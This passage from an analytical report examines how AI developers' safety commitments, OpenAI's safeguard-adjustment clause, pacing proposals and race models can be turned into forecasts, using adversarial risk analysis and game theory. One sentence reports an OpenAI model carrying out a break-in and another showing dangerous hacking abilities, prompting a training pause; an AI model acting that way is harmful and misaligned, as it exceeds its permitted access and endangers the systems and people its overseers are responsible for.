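This defence should make a forecaster cautious about the new commitments, because Anthropic can revise those too. It published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Most revisions changed only details. But the board can approve a new version after consulting the trust, and Anthropic only has to publish it by the day it takes effect. Competitors may therefore get no warning before Anthropic drops a commitment they were counting on.

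### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Anthropic's commitments concern when it will hold back or improve its safeguards. OpenAI has published a rule for when it may weaken its own. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of a new version of its main safety policy, says that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to meet four conditions:

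1. It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only in the area where the other developer has fallen short, and it must share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

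The fourth condition limits how far two companies could lower their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose both have adopted the clause, and on an invented scale OpenAI's safeguards score 80 and the rival's score 50. OpenAI may lower its safeguards to just above 50. The rival can't then use the clause to go below 50, because OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger. But a third developer with no such rule could drop to 20, which would allow the other two to go nearly as low.

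This reasoning assumes everyone agrees on whose safeguards are stronger. If one company is better at preventing theft and the other at catching misuse, each may conclude that its own safeguards are stronger, and both could then use the clause.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether an OpenAI model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply the four conditions to that judgement, so a rival's carelessness could make OpenAI more willing to release a model even without a formal adjustment.

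The clause has probably lasted longer than some forecasters expected. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model and linked to the April 2025 version, so the clause was in force then, but forecasters can't assume it will survive the rewrite.

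### Slowing down if others do

Several statements in 2026 went beyond safeguards to the speed of development. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a one-sentence open letter. In it, they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, Notebookcheck reported. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the lab Safe Superintelligence.

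The letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, so a forecaster can't get a response rule from it. It is meant to make such rules workable, since a company can hardly promise to slow down when its rivals do if it can't check whether they have.

Anthropic committed unconditionally to only one of the steps in Amodei's September essay, the use of outside evaluators. The next step, common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, requires other companies in democratic countries to take part, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The last step is coordination among governments, though the steps need not happen strictly in that order. Amodei wants companies to begin setting standards voluntarily while legislators work, and also backs tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian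 Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The November follow-up gave figures for acting alone and for acting under a common rule. Parekh reports that Anthropic's own rule is a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next one, while Amodei proposes a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic is sincere about both figures, it is willing to wait about four to six times as long when its rivals have to wait too. However, Anthropic gives up little by supporting a law that may never pass, so the larger figure is weaker evidence of what it would accept. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate and compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

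Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. Without an answer, a forecaster can't tell how Anthropic would respond to a worldwide pause. The company might support one if its main objection is that others would overtake it, but its other objections would remain.

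Other executives' remarks suggest looser rules. Semafor reported that in February the head of Google DeepMind, like Amodei, suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, replying to the September essay, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. A forecaster who took Musk at his word would predict later releases but little change in the pace of research.

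On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and Amodei. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

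Under the accord described in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agrees to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a board committee oversees the process. The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards.

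The reported terms don't limit the speed of development or penalize a company that breaks its word. The Accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits with very different safeguards. The commitment is also unconditional, unlike the step in Amodei's plan that calls for limits on pace, because the companies promise to carry out the controls whether or not a law requires them. A forecaster can use the Accord as evidence that the signatories will audit their models, but it does not imply that any of them will slow down when another does.

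### Turning a commitment into a response rule

To use a commitment in a forecast, the forecaster has to specify what triggers it, who can observe the trigger, how large the response is, and how likely the company is to follow through. The table lists these details for two of the commitments.

| | Anthropic matches safe competitors | OpenAI relaxes its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every competitor at or near the highly capable level can show that it has contained catastrophic risk | Another developer builds or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
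| Who can observe it | Anthropic, if its competitors disclose enough | OpenAI, more easily after a public release than during secret development |
| Size of response | A delay lasting until Anthropic catches up, or none if it is already level | Anything from no change to safeguards just stronger than the rival's |
| Probability of following through | High if the delay is short, less certain if it is long and costly | Uncertain even if OpenAI meets all four conditions, because the clause only permits a change |

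The entries in the last row are judgements, since neither document contains a probability.

The word "every" makes Anthropic's trigger demanding. Suppose there are four relevant competitors, each with an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument and, if it can, an 80% chance of convincing Anthropic. Each then has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of passing both tests. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all four pass is 0.64⁴, or about 17%. Real competitors would probably improve together, for instance after a new law, which would make the trigger more likely to be met, though one secretive company could still prevent that.

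The example of labs A and B shows how much these details matter. Suppose B has promised to pause if A does. Let d be the probability that B's managers obtain convincing evidence of A's pause, and f the probability that they then keep their promise. If B never pauses without such evidence, the probability that it matches is

m = d × f.

Assuming B never speeds up, A's pause changes the risk of catastrophe by −5 − 7m percentage points. A forecaster who takes the promise at face value sets m to 1 and predicts a reduction of 12 points. If d is 60% and f is 70%, then m is 42% and the reduction is about 7.9 points. If inspectors raised d to 90%, the reduction would be about 9.4 points. The forecaster must also allow for the detection lag, the time between A's change of course and B learning of it, because a late response may have little effect.

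The record is too short to estimate f well. One early test is the promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have given them less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Companies may therefore keep the easier parts of a commitment and cut back the harder ones. A forecaster could represent this with a smaller response instead of a lower probability.

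Labs also slow down for reasons unrelated to a rival's conduct. In August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold. The Free Press Journal reported that this came after one of its own models carried out a break-in and another, Astra, showed signs of dangerous hacking abilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. As with the arms budgets before 1914, labs that move together may not be reacting to one another, and a forecaster who credited their promises would overestimate f.

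### When each lab waits for the other

Even if labs always keep their promises, a forecaster may not be able to predict what they will do. Suppose labs A and B both follow the rule "I slow down if you slow down, and otherwise I race", and each can see exactly what the other is doing. Both are following the rule if they both slow down, but also if they both race. The rule excludes only the two outcomes in which one lab slows down alone.

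The same problem would arise if two labs both adopted Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors. Once both had strong safeguards, each would have to keep them. But if both had weak safeguards, neither promise would apply, so both labs could leave them weak.

In the example, if π is the probability that the labs pause together instead of racing, the risk of catastrophe is 20 − 12π percent. A forecaster who knows both rules perfectly still can't tell where π lies between 0 and 1, so the forecast can be anything from 8% to 20%.

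Rules that allow for different amounts of slowing can have a single solution. Let a and b be the number of weeks by which each lab delays its next model, and suppose each lab matches half of the other's delay:

a = b/2 and b = a/2.

The only solution is a = b = 0, so neither lab delays. If A also commits to a two-week delay whatever B does, its rule becomes a = 2 + b/2, and the solution is a delay of about 2.7 weeks for A and 1.3 weeks for B. An unconditional commitment can therefore produce more delay than its own length, because the other lab partly matches it.

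If each lab instead matches the other's delay in full and neither commits to anything unconditionally, the equations are a = b and b = a. Equal delays of any length satisfy them, whether zero or a year. To judge which delay the labs will reach, the forecaster needs to know what their managers want and what they expect each other to do.

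## Modelling a rival's decision from one side

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method for advising one side in a conflict by modelling how the other side will decide. The analyst assigns probability distributions to the rival's aims and beliefs, so doesn't have to know them. This takes more work than assigning a fixed probability to the rival's behaviour, but it requires weaker assumptions than a full game-theoretic model, in which the analyst usually supposes that each side knows what the other wants and believes.

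### The critique of event trees

Much of the interest in ARA came from counterterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced a computer model of the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents. The model was an event tree, a branching diagram of the steps in an attack with a probability on each branch. Engineers use event trees to study accidents in systems like nuclear reactors. DHS treated the terrorists' choices much like equipment failures, asking experts for their probabilities.

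A National Research Council committee reviewed the model in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and advised DHS not to use it. The committee found mathematical errors and also objected that terrorists watch their opponent's defences and look for weaknesses. It concluded that in decisions this complex, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". For example, if DHS stockpiled a vaccine against one agent, the model would show fewer deaths from that agent but leave the probability of each attack unchanged, even though terrorists would have a reason to switch to another agent.

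*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses an invented example to show that fixed probabilities can mislead even if terrorists never see the defender's analysis. Suppose terrorists can attack an eastern port with a 30% chance of success or a western port with a 60% chance. A successful attack on either would kill 1 million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at each. A simple analysis predicts an attack on the western port, which implies protecting only that one. But suppose the terrorists can find out in advance whether an attack on the western port would work. They will then attack it 60% of the time and otherwise try the eastern port. Protecting the western port alone now saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000.

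Past behaviour can mislead too. Brown and Cox imagine records in which one kind of attack succeeded 46% of the time and another 11%. A defender would probably guard against the first kind. However, elite attackers had made most of the attempts of the first kind, and ordinary attackers had made nearly all those of the second. Within each group, the second kind succeeded about twice as often as the first. If the new defences pushed both groups towards the second kind, each group's success rate would roughly double.

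### How the method works

An analyst using ARA takes four steps:

1. Write down the advised side's own decision, including its options, the possible outcomes and how much it values each outcome.
2. Write down the rival's decision as the rival sees it, with a probability distribution for every aim or belief the analyst is unsure about.
3. Draw a value from each distribution, work out which option would then be best for the rival, and repeat this thousands of times.
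4. Use the results to predict how the rival would respond to each of the advised side's options, and choose the option with the best average result.

In symbols, let a be the advised side's choice, b the rival's choice and s the outcome. U(b, s) is how much the rival values the outcome, and P(s | a, b) is the probability the rival gives it. The analyst draws both from distributions. In each draw, the rival's expected payoff from b is

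V(a, b) = Σₛ U(b, s) P(s | a, b)

and the probability that the rival responds to a with b is

p(b | a) = Pr[V(a, b) is the highest of the rival's expected payoffs].

In practice, this is the fraction of draws in which b comes out best. The advised side then chooses the a that maximises

Σ_b p(b | a) Σₛ u(a, s) p(s | a, b)

where u and p(s | a, b) are its own values and probabilities.

The distribution p(b | a) is a response rule that the analyst derives from the rival's reasons. A forecaster who is only predicting a policy's effects, and not advising on whether to adopt it, can stop after deriving p(b | a).

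Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues give a small example in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*. An attacker sees whether a target has a defence and attacks if the chance of success seems high enough. The analyst doesn't know the attacker's threshold, but thinks low thresholds are more likely than high ones, with an average of one-third. The analyst expects the attacker to put the chance of success between 50% and 100% without the defence, and between 10% and 40% with it. Simulating a million draws from these beliefs gives a 92% probability of an attack without the defence and 43% with it.

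Suppose the defender estimates that an attack has a 75% chance of success without the defence and a 25% chance with it. An analyst who kept the probability of an attack at 92% would expect the defence to cut the risk of a successful attack from 69% to 23%. The ARA estimate of the risk with the defence is lower, at about 11%, because the defence also deters some attacks.

### Simulating lab B

The example of labs A and B is already a simple case of ARA, with one unknown: q, the confidence of B's managers that A's pause is sincere. With every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely, B matches the pause with probability 1/3, so the risk of catastrophe is

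1/3 × 8% + 2/3 × 15% = 12.7%.

With verification, which limits q to values from 0.5 to 1, the probability rises to 2/3 and the risk falls to 10.3%.

A real analyst would be unsure about the payoffs too. Let t be B's payoff for carrying on while A truly pauses, which was 8 in the original game and 11 in the prisoner's dilemma. Pausing is at least as good for B's managers when

2 + 8q ≥ tq + 6(1 − q), or q ≥ 4/(14 − t)

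for values of t below 14. If t is more than 10, the required confidence is above 100% and B never pauses. An analyst who doesn't know which game the labs are in can draw t as well as q. Four draws might look like this, with t between 6 and 12:

| t | B's confidence in A | Confidence B needs | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 57% | Pause |
| 9 | 70% | 80% | Carry on |
| 6.5 | 40% | 53% | Carry on |
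| 11 | 95% | No level is enough | Carry on |

If all values of t in that range are equally likely, B pauses in about 20% of draws and the risk is about 13.6%. With verification, B pauses in about 41% of draws and the risk is about 12.1%.

A's decision can depend on these numbers. Suppose A's managers would accept the losses from a pause only if it cut the risk by at least 7 percentage points from the 20% they face if both labs race. A pause cuts it by 6.4 points without verification and 7.9 with it, so they should pause only if they can arrange verification with little further loss. An analyst who assumed that B would carry on whatever A did would find a reduction of 5 points with or without verification, and would advise against pausing.

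### Choices the rival cannot see

So far the rival has chosen after seeing what the advised side did. If both sides choose at the same time, or the advised side acts in secret, the rival can respond only to what it expects. The analyst then also needs a distribution for the rival's forecast of the advised side's choice. For instance, if lab A slowed down secretly, lab B's behaviour would depend on how likely B thought a slowdown was.

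In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua use the example of US authorities deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. Terrorists must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing if marshals are aboard. The analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the terrorists can work through the authorities' decision, and a 20% chance that their reasoning is harder to model. The simulation gives an 84% chance of an attempt by the first type and 39% by the second, for an overall probability of 75%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the expected value of using marshals is 74, compared with 46 for not using them.

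The 75% is a rough figure, but with the payoffs in the example, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%.

Often the rival sees an action but not the private information behind it. Lab B can see A's announcement but not whether A is sincere. Rios and Rios Insua also describe a defender who has secretly divided its resources equally between two sites. An attacker will see any transfer between the sites, but doesn't know the original split and probably overestimates what the first site had. They advise the defender to move 15% of the total from the first site to the second. The attacker will probably still think the first site is better protected, and attacks the second with 94% probability. Because the second site now has 65% of the resources, the chance that the attack fails rises from 50% to about 63%.

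The defender benefits partly because the move affects what the attacker believes about the original split. An announcement by lab A could also affect what lab B's managers believe. If they took it as a sign that A had run into technical trouble, they might see a chance to get ahead and be less inclined to pause.

### Cutting off the regress

An analyst who tries to work out what B expects of A can end up in the same regress as the fugitive at the three bridges. Game theorists usually avoid this by assuming common knowledge, which means each side knows the relevant facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on without limit. Rios and Rios Insua consider this assumption unrealistic when adversaries try to hide information from each other.

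They recommend modelling as many steps as the available information supports, then using a distribution that expresses ignorance about the next one. The analyst should then check whether other reasonable distributions would change the advice. If they would, the analyst needs more information.

In the two-lab example, the analyst expresses ignorance about q by treating every value as equally likely. The predicted risk depends heavily on this assumption. If q could only lie between 0 and 0.6, B would never match the pause and the risk would be 15% instead of 12.7%. The analyst would therefore want evidence about how B's managers see A, such as their private reactions to earlier promises, before relying on the 12.7%.

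Level-k reasoning, in which each player responds to an opponent who reasons one level lower, also ends the regress. People rarely reason beyond level 2, so the analyst can usually stop there. Banks and colleagues point out that each extra level also adds another set of payoffs and probabilities to estimate.

Suppose a level-0 lab A ignores B and announces a pause, which is sincere with probability r. A level-1 lab B pauses if r is at least 2/3. If A's payoffs mirror B's, a level-2 lab A actually pauses if it expects B to pause and secretly continues otherwise. Each higher level makes the same choice as the one below. At every level above 0, the labs therefore pause if r is 70% and continue if r is 60%. The analyst's choice of r decides the result, whatever the number of levels.

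An analyst who doesn't know how the rival reasons can consider several types of rival. Banks and colleagues suggest, for example, giving a one-third chance each to a rival who looks for an equilibrium, a level-0 rival and a level-1 rival. The analyst predicts the distribution of choices for each type of rival, then averages the three distributions.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

The idea of assigning probabilities to an opponent's choices predates ARA. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued that a player should assign subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief, to the opponents' possible moves and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. No principle of rationality determines those probabilities. Levi (1998) explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* that Kadane and Larkey treated whether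 the other players are rational as an empirical question.

The game theorist John Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this approach throws away important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He argued that a player's probabilities should follow from that information. He added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even when the players aren't completely rational.

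Harsanyi's objection is strong in the version of the two-lab game where B gets 11 for carrying on while A pauses. Whatever A does, B does better by carrying on, so an analyst who is sure of the payoffs and of B's rationality shouldn't give B a 30% chance of pausing just because its managers sound cooperative.

Kadane and Larkey have the better case when that payoff is 8. Both labs pausing and both carrying on are then equilibria, so the analyst can't tell which to expect from rationality alone. Liu and Xiong (2017) raise this problem in *On the Decision-Theoretic Account of Game Theory with Subjective Probabilities* and add that an equilibrium requires the players' expectations about each other to be correct. Two rational labs can easily guess wrong. For example, A might pause because it expects B to join, while B carries on because it expects A to bluff.

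Liu and Xiong discuss a compromise called rationalizability. It rules out choices that could never be a rational player's best response, given that the others are also rational, and leaves the probabilities of the remaining choices to the player's judgement. With the payoff of 11, only carrying on remains, while with 8 both options remain and the analyst has to estimate how likely each is.

Experiments give another reason not to assume too much rationality. In the centipede game, which Liu and Xiong describe, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, for up to 100 rounds. Both can gain if the game goes on for a while, but each would rather stop than let the other stop on the next turn. The player with the last turn should therefore stop, so the other should stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the first round. In experiments, people seldom follow this reasoning.

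ARA uses subjective probabilities, as Kadane and Larkey wanted, and supplies the procedure they lacked for estimating a rival's choices. This procedure normally assumes that the rival chooses what is best for itself, which uses part of the information Harsanyi wanted to keep. It doesn't assume that the rival knows what the analyst believes.

Harsanyi represented an opponent with unknown aims as one of several possible "types", each with a probability. Banks and colleagues show that this gives the same advice as ARA if the rival sees the advised side's choice before responding, with each draw in the simulation corresponding to a type. If the two sides choose simultaneously, the advice can differ, because Harsanyi's approach also assumes that both sides know and share the probabilities for the types.

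### Comparisons with other methods

In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) compared ARA with standard risk analysis on the problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material, and also applied event trees, decision trees and game theory, among other methods. They found that directly estimating the probabilities of an attacker's choices is complex, particularly because the attacker adapts to the defence. ARA and a similar method called intelligent adversary risk analysis break the task into simpler judgements and show how the attacker adapts and how the risk shifts as a result.

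This is a good reason to use ARA when a policy might change a rival's behaviour. However, Merrick and Parnell compared the methods on illustrative examples, not records of real smuggling attempts, so their results don't show that ARA predicts attackers' behaviour more accurately.

Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that ARA tends to give more precise probabilities than asking experts directly. In their main comparison, the variance of the directly estimated attack probabilities was about 0.056, while that of the ARA estimates was about 0.00002. But they assumed that the direct estimates could fall almost anywhere, whereas they calculated the ARA estimates by repeating a simulation with the same distributions each time. The ARA estimates therefore differed only because of the luck of the draw. For an attack probability of two-thirds and 10,000 draws, luck alone gives a variance of

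(2/3 × 1/3)/10,000 ≈ 0.00002.

More draws would reduce the variance further but would not improve the experts' judgement of the attacker. Ríos Insua and colleagues planned behavioural experiments to test the method, and those would be more informative than extra draws.

Brown and Cox suggest avoiding a single distribution if the attacker may have information the defender lacks. The defender would list all the plausible probabilities and choose the action whose worst expected result is least bad. If lab B can only pause or carry on, A's pause leaves a risk between 8% and 15%, compared with 20% when both labs race, so pausing is safer even in the worst case. If B might also speed up, the worst case after a pause is 22%. Under this rule A would then not pause, even if B was very unlikely to speed up. ARA would take that low probability into account, but its advice would depend on how accurate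 the estimate was.

### AI governance

There appear to be no published uses of ARA in AI governance. Banks and colleagues list applications to Somali piracy, railway security, cybersecurity and attempts to fool machine-learning classifiers, but none to the choices of AI developers or their regulators. The closest work uses full games. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023), for example, models regulators and AI companies as players in a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds after seeing it. An analyst could adapt such a model for ARA by taking the regulator's side and replacing each company's assumed payoffs with probability distributions.

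Published commitments would help estimate those distributions. OpenAI's adjustment clause, for instance, is evidence that the company cares about falling behind less careful rivals, but it does not show how much. Estimating what managers believe about each other would be harder, because they have reasons to hide it.

Modelling also gets harder as the number of actors grows. Four rival labs with three options each can respond in 3⁴ = 81 ways, and the analyst needs a probability for each combination. Banks and colleagues suggest simplifying this by treating opponents' choices as independent after accounting for what they have in common. This could work for labs that react separately to the same law, but not for labs that are coordinating a pause.

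Labs also face the same rivals repeatedly. After one pause, B's managers would know more about A's sincerity, and A would know more about how B responds. Banks and colleagues describe extending ARA to repeated interactions as an open problem. In principle, the analyst can update the distributions after each move, but must also allow for rivals who act now to influence what others believe later.

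## Developers that choose their speed once

A forecaster can also make every developer a player and solve for all their choices together, instead of taking one side as in ARA. In the simplest such models, each developer picks a speed or a level of safety once and keeps to it until the race ends. The forecast is the equilibrium. To estimate a policy's effect, the forecaster changes an input, such as the number of developers, and finds the new equilibrium.

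### An early model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weak team can catch up by cutting precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

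Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

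or s = 1 if μ is at least en. With μ = 2 and e = 1, five teams choose s = 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Two teams choose s = 1 and the risk is zero.

A forecaster who held safety fixed at 0.4 would expect merging the five teams into two to leave the risk unchanged, because only the winner's precautions matter and every team takes the same ones. The merger affects the risk only because the teams change their precautions in response. Reducing enmity works the same way. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the five teams double their safety to 0.8 and the risk drops to 20%.

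The surprising result concerns information. With the same values of μ and e, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to stay in the race. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions when the runner-up is close behind. Even so, the risk can be lower when capability is public. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, it is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own. Extra teams can slightly reduce the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to beat many others.

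In the example of labs A and B, inspectors reduced the risk, but these results suggest that they could make both labs less careful if they also revealed how close the two were. Someone forecasting the effect of inspections therefore needs to know what the inspectors will disclose.

### Market structure and computing power

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

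In the model, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The same cutoff matters for limits on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the cutoff. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make a race between a few firms safer, because the firms can spend more on both safety and speed. In such a race, a chip tax could slow AI down but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

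In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that the race will stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competition can also cause delay, because firms may hold back a system to learn from a rival's experience, although a first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early.

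### Putting numbers on the race

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much faster labs go when they compete than they would under a common rule. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers the takeoff, which runs from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It has three identical labs, each with computing power that doubles every six months. At the start, each lab picks the share x of its computing power that it will spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. With x at 50%, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates, so the second half of the gain in capability takes only the last three months.

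The hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

λ = (h + kḞ)e^(−S)

where F is capability and Ḟ is how fast it grows. The term h is the danger of having a model of a given capability at all, and kḞ is the danger of training stronger ones. Both h and k change with capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows by 0.086 a month. A year of safety research therefore multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36.

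The cumulative hazard H is the hazard summed over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

Going slower lowers H because a lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also raises H because the lab spends more months exposed to danger. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as how much one more month of delay reduces H. At 50% research, V is 8.3% a month, so if all three labs took a month longer, H would fall by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points.

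Labs also want to arrive early because one of them will win a commercial prize worth Π. If lab n finishes after T_n months, its chance of winning is

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / Σ_m e^(−κT_m)

where the sum runs over all the labs and κ measures how much speed counts. With κ at 0.075, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time. Every lab, whether or not it wins, also keeps a business worth B if there is no catastrophe. With N labs and a monthly discount rate r, lab n's payoff is

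U_n = e^(−H̄) × e^(−rT_n) × (Πp_n + B)

where H̄ is the average of the labs' cumulative hazards. The three factors are the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, the discount for finishing late and the expected reward.

### Why each lab goes too fast

Suppose all the labs are going at the same speed and one considers taking a month longer. Since it causes only one Nth of the hazard, it reduces the industry's cumulative hazard by V/N. In return it loses r through discounting, and it becomes less likely to win the prize. If π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value, the worse odds cost the lab a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected reward. The delay is worthwhile if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition for a racing equilibrium:

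V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Now suppose a common rule sets one research share for every lab to maximise their total payoff. One more month of delay then reduces the industry's hazard by the full V, and nobody's odds of winning change. The labs should therefore slow down until

V = r

Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. For a racing lab to delay, a month of delay has to be worth about 8.3% (0.75% + 7.5%). Under the common rule, it has to be worth only 0.25%, one thirty-third as much.

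| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so even with a 0.06% share going to capability research, the labs end up putting more computing power into it than racing labs do at the start. The long, safe takeoff therefore depends on labs continuing to buy chips at the old rate while using only a tiny share of them to improve their models.

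The common rule maximises what the labs earn, and leaves out both the benefits to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Even so, a race is a bad outcome for the labs themselves. To see which game they are in, suppose each lab must choose between 50% research and 0.06%. Gan's formula gives one lab these payoffs, in multiples of B:

| | Both rivals race | Both rivals go slowly |
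|---|---|---|
| This lab races | 0.48 | 2.24 |
| This lab goes slowly | 0.34 | 1.58 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, although all three would be more than three times better off if they all went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so assurances alone would not stop the race.

Adding labs raises the total risk. Two labs would spend 11% on capability research and face a 53% risk, while four would spend 95%, the most they can, and face 81%. In these calculations, an extra lab adds danger only by making every lab hurry. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tries, from one lab to five.

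Labs would move at the coordinated pace without a speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them forward together. Each lab would then weigh the whole industry's hazard against its own discounting, which again gives V = r. Real labs, however, publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

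### When one lab holds back

Suppose lab A commits to a slow pace, and its rivals, B and C, then choose whatever serves them best. In the table, the risks with B and C fixed are calculated using Gan's hazard formula, with both still at 50% research. The other figures are Gan's own.

| A's research share | Risk if B and C stay at 50% | B and C's best response | Risk if B and C respond | Risk if all three follow A's pace |
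|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 61% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 67% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 69% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

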